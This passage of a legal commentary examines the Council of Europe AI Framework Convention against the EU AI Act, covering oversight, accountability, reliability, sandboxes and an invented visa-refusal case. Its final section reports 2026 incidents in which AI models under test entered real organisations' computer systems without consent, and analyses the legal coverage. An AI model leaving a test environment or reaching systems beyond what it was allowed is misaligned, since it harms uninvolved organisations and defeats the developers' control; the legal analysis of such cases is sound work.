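The Convention deals with chatbots separately, in Article 15(2). The July draft gave everyone "the right to know" that they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The final text only requires each Party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified. The drafters expected the duty to cover chatbots on government websites but not police operations that would fail if people were notified. Stoyanova objects that people who do not know about a system cannot challenge it. The AI Act is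 also firmer than the Convention here, requiring suppliers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, except in obvious cases and some law enforcement uses.

### Oversight, human review and supervisory bodies

Oversight in Article 8 means any way of monitoring, evaluating and guiding AI activities. The drafters' examples include audits, certification and impact assessments. They also include ethical guidelines and awareness programmes, which would provide very little oversight on their own. The French text uses "contrôle", which usually implies checking or inspection and so suggests a stricter form of oversight.

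Human review of an individual decision comes under Article 15(1), on procedural safeguards. The December 2023 draft of this paragraph began by "recognising the importance of human review", with "oversight" as alternative wording. The final text mentions neither, but the commentary still gives human oversight, including review before or after a decision, as an example of an effective safeguard. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, wording that also appears in the preamble to the EU AI Act. An official who routinely approves a machine's recommendations would not meet that standard if they had no real power to disagree.

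An annual audit of a hospital's triage software is oversight under Article 8, and a doctor who re-examines a patient the software ranked low is carrying out human review. Article 26 requires supervisory bodies, and a health ombudsman who checks whether hospitals respect the Convention could be one.

Stoyanova describes how the negotiators weakened these bodies. The 2022 zero draft required "national supervisory authorities", whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. The revised zero draft removed the power to ban, the July 2023 draft replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms", and the December draft deleted the reference to supervision.

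The final text still requires these bodies to be independent. The commentary explains this as independence from the executive and the legislature, but accepts oversight units inside government bodies. Stoyanova points out that the commentary does not mention independence from private companies, which may influence the technical standards that the oversight bodies use.

People who work on a system are often the first to know that something is wrong with it. The December draft contained a separate article, also in brackets, requiring "appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers" in relation to AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The negotiators dropped it, and the public documents do not show who objected.

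Whistleblowing remains in paragraph 64 of the Explanatory Report, which states that "one option, in some cases, could be" to protect insiders from retaliation if they report misconduct or disclose whether AI companies' public statements are true. The paragraph also refers to a 2014 Council of Europe recommendation on whistleblowers, but it places no duty on Parties. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act extends the Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

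### Accountability, responsibility, liability and remedies

Article 9 refers to "accountability" and "responsibility". English speakers often use the two terms interchangeably, and Stoyanova finds it unclear why the drafters included both. The Council of Europe's French text helps to distinguish them. It refers to a duty to give an account of one's conduct ("obligation de rendre des comptes") and a duty to take responsibility for the harm ("d'assumer la responsabilité"). Both differ from legal liability and from remedies.

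Suppose a town council's software wrongly cuts a disabled man's home care:

- Accountability means that the council must explain to an auditor or court what it did and why.
- Responsibility means that someone can attribute the mistake to a particular body, such as the council that failed to test the software.
- Liability is a legal consequence for whoever is at fault or otherwise answerable, such as damages or a fine.
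- A remedy is what the man himself obtains, for example the restoration of his care.

Article 9 requires accountability and responsibility. Civil and criminal liability appear in the commentary only as measures that a Party "may" use, although "responsabilité", the word in the French text, is also the ordinary French legal term for liability. The drafters emphasised "clear lines of responsibility" and the ability to trace decisions to specific people or organisations. They did not settle whether a system's developer or its user should answer for a fault. Under the OECD's accountability principle, AI actors should similarly answer for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles, and keep data, processes and decisions traceable.

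The negotiators also had to decide what people should be accountable for. In July 2023, the wording was "violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms". The December draft offered a choice between "violations of human rights" and "adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It also had "that seek" in brackets before "to ensure", which would have softened the duty. The final text takes the stronger option on both points, using the broader phrase and omitting "that seek".

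"Adverse impacts" fits companies better than "violations". Human rights treaties bind states, and it is often legally doubtful whether a company can violate them. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights therefore refer to "adverse human rights impacts". "Adverse impacts" also covers harm without an identifiable victim. For example, AI-generated messages that give thousands of voters the wrong polling date damage the election even if nobody can prove that a particular person lost their vote.

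Paragraph 67 of the Explanatory Report further narrows the phrase "adverse impacts", explaining that it refers "principally" to the obligations and commitments that already apply to each Party, including the established notion of a human rights violation. A government could therefore argue that an impact which breaches no existing obligation falls outside Article 9. The argument is not conclusive, because "principally" does not mean "only", and the negotiators had the narrower term available but did not choose it. Under the commentary, Parties are also expected to make those responsible for AI consider risks before any violation occurs.

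Article 14, on remedies, kept the phrase "violations of human rights". It requires accessible and effective remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a Party's international obligations. Someone may therefore have to account for an adverse impact even if nobody has a right to a remedy for it.

To support remedies, Parties must ensure that systems with the potential to "significantly affect" human rights are documented. Affected people must have enough information to contest decisions made or "substantially informed" by such a system, and a way to complain to the authorities. Stoyanova criticises these thresholds because human rights law requires remedies even for minor interferences, and because it is unclear who decides what is significant. The commentary leaves that judgement to each Party. However, Article 21 preserves existing rights, so the thresholds cannot reduce the protection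 people already have.

### An invented example: a refused visa

Leila applies for a visa to visit her husband, who lives in a non-EU country that is a Party to the Convention. The immigration ministry has bought a system that scores how likely applicants are to overstay. It rates Leila "high risk", and an official refuses the visa on that basis. The system has attached another woman's record of overstaying to Leila's file. The company that made the system can list its inputs but cannot fully explain Leila's score.

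The Convention applies in full to the ministry, and the drafters confirmed that this includes procurement, so the ministry still has the same duties when it buys the system from someone else.

Under Article 8, the state's rules should ensure that the company tells the ministry what the system is for, how the company tested it and where it is unreliable. The ministry could demand this information in the purchase contract. Under Article 14, authorised bodies must receive the relevant documentation. It is less certain what information Leila herself is entitled to. The duty to notify people about chatbots does not apply to her, because she never interacted with the system. Article 14 requires the authorities to give affected people information "where appropriate and applicable", but Stoyanova finds no clear duty to tell them that an AI system was used.

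Leila's case probably meets the thresholds in Article 14, since the refusal affects her family life and the official relied on the score. If so, she should receive enough information to contest the decision. She might learn from a list of factors that past overstays affect the score, but she would also need to see the record the system used about her. She could then expose the mistake in that record, even though nobody can explain the score.

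An explanation would be less useful if the fault lay in the model itself. Suppose the data were correct but the system penalised a travel pattern common among people of Leila's nationality. Nothing in her own file would reveal this. Auditors or a supervisory body would have to compare the scores of many applicants to find it, so oversight can reveal errors that transparency towards individuals would miss.

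Article 9 requires that someone answer for the mistake. The ministry is the obvious candidate because it made the decision and chose the system. Depending on their contract, it may be able to recover its costs from the company. The state would be in breach if its law let the ministry and the company blame each other, with no procedure for establishing who was responsible.

National law determines most of what Leila can obtain, including whether she can appeal, who has to prove the error and whether she receives compensation. Human rights law may not fill the gaps. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that people who apply for a visa at a state's embassy abroad do not come within that state's jurisdiction merely by applying. Leila's husband might have a stronger case, based on his own right to family life.

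### The same refusal in an EU country

The EU AI Act classes systems that help authorities to examine visa applications as high-risk. It gives the ministry and its supplier more precise duties than the Convention does, but most of them do not apply yet:

| Rule in the EU AI Act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The supplier tells the ministry about the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks, and helps it to interpret the output. | 2 December 2027 |
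| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The supplier designs the system so that people can override it. The ministry assigns competent staff with the authority to do so. | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to applicants (Article 26) | The ministry tells applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | The ministry explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | 2 August 2026, but see below |

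The European Union planned to apply the rules on such systems from August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. If a supplier puts a visa system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the supplier and the ministry have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

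The amendments did not postpone the right to an explanation, but applicants will probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them start then. Leila could use the right to learn what part the score played in the refusal, but the Act does not entitle her to an account of how the model works.

For now, EU data protection law offers people subject to automated decisions more protection than the Convention does. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on that score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must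 submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Article 8 of the Convention also requires competing interests to be balanced, but does not specify who must do this.

Compensation is harder to obtain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination or an invasion of privacy does not by itself create liability, so Leila could not use the directive to claim for a missed visit to her husband.

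In 2022, the Commission separately proposed an AI liability directive that might have helped Leila. It would have applied to claims based on fault, which could have included violations of fundamental rights where national law allowed compensation for them. Claimants would have gained access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Leila's claim for damages would therefore depend mainly on national rules about the liability of public authorities. The EU can still comply with Article 9 of the Convention, which requires accountability but does not guarantee compensation.

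## Reliability and safe innovation: Articles 12 and 13

An AI system can give wrong answers even when the public authority using it can explain how it works and accept responsibility for it. Article 12 of the Convention covers the reliability of AI systems, and Article 13 covers how developers can try out new ones without harming people. These are the weakest duties in Chapter III, and the July 2023 draft contained stronger versions of both.

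### Article 12: reliability

Article 12 requires each Party to take, "as appropriate", measures to "promote" the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security.

The treaty does not define reliability, but the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists its main elements. Software that looks for fractures in X-ray images can illustrate them:

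- Accuracy is how often the software is right, counting both the fractures it misses and those it reports by mistake.
- Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change, for example when a hospital has an older scanner that produces blurrier images.
- Safety means that its failures do not injure anyone. It might alert a doctor to an image it cannot read instead of reporting the image as normal.
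- Security means that attackers cannot tamper with it or use it to reach patients' files.
- Performance is how well it does its job in practice, including whether results arrive in time for an emergency department.
- Data quality and integrity mean that the training images carry the right labels and that nobody has corrupted them.

The drafters wanted AI systems to be "secure and safe by design", which means that developers treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's lifecycle.

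Trust is not obviously worth promoting for its own sake. The drafters named excessive trust in machines as a source of discrimination, and a doctor who trusts a poor X-ray system may do more harm than one who ignores it. The Explanatory Report, though not Article 12 itself, therefore refers to "justified" trust, which people have good reason to feel because someone has checked the system.

The Council of Europe's drafts and final text show how the duty shrank:

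| Text | Title | Duty | Qualities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | Safety, security and robustness | "ensure" that adequate requirements "are in place" | eight, including safety, robustness and data quality |
| December 2023 draft | Reliability and trust | either "ensure" that requirements apply, or "promote" reliability by measures that "could include" them | eleven, now including accuracy |
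| Final text | Reliability | "promote" reliability, "as appropriate", by measures that "could include" requirements | quality and security |

A state with no rules on the safety or robustness of AI would have breached the July wording, but it could comply with the final wording by funding research or publishing guidance. Most of the list of qualities now appears only in the Explanatory Report, which is not binding. The English article no longer mentions safety, though the French version may still cover it, because "sécurité" can mean safety or security.

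The public drafts do not show who wanted the change. The July wording was only the chair's proposal, and the whole article was in square brackets in December.

Article 16, on risk management, makes up for some of the loss. It requires Parties to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require developers to test systems before first use and after significant changes. A state that did nothing about a dangerously unreliable system would more clearly breach Article 16 than Article 12.

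### The dropped principle on health and the environment

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft would have required parties to adopt or maintain measures "to preserve health [and the environment]" in AI activities, a principle that the final Convention lacks. Only the environment was in brackets, which suggests that health was less controversial, although states had reserved their position on every provision. The article was not in the July 2023 draft, and it had been removed by March 2024.

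Both 2023 drafts also required risk management to take account of the "preservation of the environment", and the final text omits this too. The preamble does encourage states to consider wider risks, including those to health, the environment and employment, and Article 19 lists environmental implications among the matters for public consultation.

The Explanatory Report does not explain the removal. It does confine the treaty to the Council of Europe's mandate of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a state that opposed the principle could have argued that the principle fell outside that mandate.

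The environment lost more protection than health did. The right to life already obliges the state to act if a medical AI system endangers patients, but a data centre's use of water and electricity usually raises a human rights issue only if it seriously affects particular people. The EU AI Act's objectives include protecting health, safety and the environment, and the OECD AI Principles list protecting the natural environment among the benefits AI should bring.

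### Technical standards and the EU and OECD rules

The drafters expected Article 12 to rely heavily on technical standards. These are agreed specifications, usually written by committees of experts, many from industry. A standard for X-ray software might specify how developers measure accuracy and on what kinds of images. Assurance schemes, such as audits and certification, then provide evidence that a system meets the standard. The commentary links this evidence to the accountability duty in Article 9, because documentation lets outsiders check whether developers followed the rules.

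The drafters partly acknowledged the limits of standards, writing that standards bodies must work transparently and inclusively, and in a way that encourages consistency with human rights. A standard can define how to count the genuine visitors whom a visa system wrongly flags, but how many such errors a state may accept is a political and legal question that engineers have no special authority to answer.

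The EU AI Act sets binding requirements where Article 12 only suggests them. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the accuracy level in the instructions. They must also guard against faults, feedback loops in which a system learns from its own biased output, and attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in the training data. The EU has postponed these requirements, along with other high-risk rules.

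The Act does not say what level of accuracy is "appropriate", so it depends on standards as well. If a supplier follows an official EU standard, authorities presume that its system complies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A treaty that relies on standards can face the same delays, although Article 12 sets no deadline that a Party could miss.

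The OECD principle on robustness, security and safety is not binding, but it is more detailed than Article 12. Under this principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. People should also be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

### Article 13: safe innovation

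Under Article 13, each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" controlled environments where developers can build, try out and test AI systems under the supervision of public authorities.

The July 2023 draft of the safe innovation article stated that each Party "shall provide for" a controlled regulatory environment for testing AI for research and innovation. The December draft replaced "shall" with "is called upon to" and offered "enable, as appropriate, the establishment of" as an alternative to "provide for". The final text uses the weaker "enable" wording.

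The purpose also changed. The July article aimed to protect people from harm caused by the tests themselves. The final article begins with "fostering innovation" and treats the avoidance of harm as a condition. It also covers development and experiments, as well as tests.

The best-known controlled environment is the regulatory sandbox, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines as a supervised space for testing products in real-world conditions before they go on the market. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for a computer environment that they have isolated from other systems, which need not involve a regulator.) Under the EU AI Act, a regulatory sandbox works roughly as follows:

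1. A company applies with a system that it has not yet released, and the authority selects the participants.
2. The company and the authority agree on a plan that covers the purpose, methods, duration and safeguards of the test.
3. The company develops or tests the system, sometimes on real users. The authority advises it on the law and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
4. If a serious risk emerges that the company cannot reduce, the authority can suspend or end the test.
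5. The authority writes an exit report, which the company can later use as evidence that its system complies with the Act.

The company remains liable for damage to other people. But if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaches of the AI Act during the test.

A Party can follow Article 13 without setting up a sandbox. The Explanatory Report also mentions special guidance, in which a regulator explains how it will apply existing rules to a new kind of system, and no-action letters. In a no-action letter, a regulator tells a company that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a planned activity, as long as the company does only what it has described. Both take fewer resources than a sandbox, but neither requires the regulator to watch the system in operation.

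### Do sandboxes work?

The drafters' main argument for sandboxes was that developers can address some risks only at the design stage, and a sandbox lets a regulator raise those risks before a product has customers. Regulators also learn about a technology that changes faster than the law, and small companies get legal advice they could not otherwise afford.

Much of the evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, where the United Kingdom's regulator opened one in 2016. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2020 OECD report that found sandboxes may help authorities and new companies communicate, and a World Bank study of financial technology that confirmed such benefits. The World Bank also warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that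 companies in the British sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than companies outside it. Investors evidently valued admission, but the finding does not show that the products became safer.

A Norwegian case is closer to the Convention's concerns. In 2021 the country's data protection authority admitted the national welfare agency to its AI sandbox with a tool for predicting how long people would stay on sick leave. The two bodies concluded that the agency had a legal basis for using such a tool, but doubted whether the law allowed it to train the tool on past claimants' records. The privacy problem thus came to light in the sandbox, before the tool affected anyone's benefits.

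One objection to sandboxes is that they benefit companies more than the people on whom the companies test their systems. The EU AI Act generally requires informed consent from the people involved in real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, while for tests inside one, the authority agrees on the safeguards with the company. Article 13 of the Convention does not mention consent, notice or compensation. A state that let a company test a benefits system on real claimants would still have to respect their human rights, but it would find no guidance in Article 13 on how to do so.

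Critics also fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. An official who has spent a year helping a company improve its product may be reluctant to find fault with it later. Publishing the results would help outsiders judge, but under the AI Act an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

Sandboxes can also become a way of loosening the rules. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, under which companies may receive temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Divissenko describes the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues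 that the AI Act's room for constant experimentation makes its rules less stable. Article 13 permits such exemptions as long as they do not adversely affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The EU's duty to set up sandboxes

The EU AI Act makes the suggestion in Article 13 mandatory. Each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others. The deadline was originally 2 August 2026 but is now 2 August 2027, according to the current text in the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

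In May 2026 only one of the 27 EU member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). *Unlocking innovation AI regulatory sandboxes across the EU* names two that had already launched one, Denmark and Spain. The counts may differ because a programme that advises companies on AI and data protection does not necessarily meet all the AI Act's conditions. On either count, most governments did not yet have the sandbox that EU law was about to require, so the much softer Article 13 is unlikely to prompt many states to act.

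Article 13 contains almost the same idea as the OECD's recommendation that governments consider using experimentation to provide a controlled environment for testing AI systems and scaling them up. The article puts this advice into a treaty but hardly increases its legal force, which probably made it easy for states outside Europe to accept. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, supports AI sandboxes throughout the country, according to *Global AI sandboxes* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

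### The research exemption

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" from the Convention. The exemption does not apply if developers carry out tests or similar activities in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A university that trains a face recognition model on artificial images is therefore exempt, but the exemption ends if it tests the model on passengers at a railway station.

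The July 2023 draft had a similar exemption, but it also applied to systems that were already available. In December, one option would have allowed research that complied with domestic law, leaving the limits to each state. Another proposal would have expressly included research. The final version is narrower than the July draft because it does not exempt new experiments on a system that people already use.

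The exemption is also temporary in effect. The drafters wrote that once a system becomes available, it must in principle comply with the Convention, including in its design. A company could not defend a discriminatory product by pointing out that it chose the training data during the research phase.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026 several AI models entered the computer systems of real organisations while their developers were testing them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents. The tests were supposed to take place in controlled conditions, and the organisations had not agreed to take part.

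The Convention was not in force, so no state was in breach of it. If it had been in force, the first step would have been to establish whether the models were already available for use, because the research exemption would not have applied to any that were.

Whether the Convention would have covered the tests of unreleased models depends on how one reads "potential to interfere" in Article 3(3). The reading that fits the text better is that it would have. Article 3(3) refers to the way developers carry out a test, regardless of what they believed about it, and a test of a model's hacking abilities has the potential to expose private files and messages if the model can reach the internet. The word "potential" also means that nobody has to prove that the model actually read or copied personal data. A developer could still argue that it had designed a closed test, which had no such potential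 until something went wrong.

However, the developers are private companies, so a Party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" for the private sector might not have had to apply Chapter III to them. The EU's declaration on private actors covers those who supply or use AI systems in the EU, but it is uncertain whether that includes a company still testing a model, especially outside Europe.

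A similar dispute has arisen over the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that leaves a closed test by accident does not fit that definition well. The Convention's exception depends on the potential for harm, so it could apply where the AI Act's does not. In its memorandum, reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission treats the two exemptions as aligned and overlooks this difference.

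Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers consider testing outside the AI Act's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's lifecycle, starting with its main training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier testing incident, which implies that at least some duties apply during testing. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026. Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as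 probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

If the lawyers are right, the EU may also have a problem under the Convention, because it relies mainly on the AI Act to implement the treaty. It would have to show that other EU rules, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, address the risks of such tests.

Under Article 13, a state would have had to do very little in these cases. A government could have offered supervised test environments, but the article does not require companies to use them. The July 2023 wording might have required more, since one could read it as placing all testing for research and innovation under supervision. Supervision would not have guaranteed a different result, because supervisors can also overlook a faulty connection, but they could have insisted that someone independent of the developer check the test environment before the test began.

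Article 25(2) could have been more useful. It applies despite the research exemption and requires Parties to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about risks to human rights, including those that arise "in research contexts". After the first incident, a Party that knew the details would have had reason to share them, and developers elsewhere could then have checked their own test environments for the same fault.
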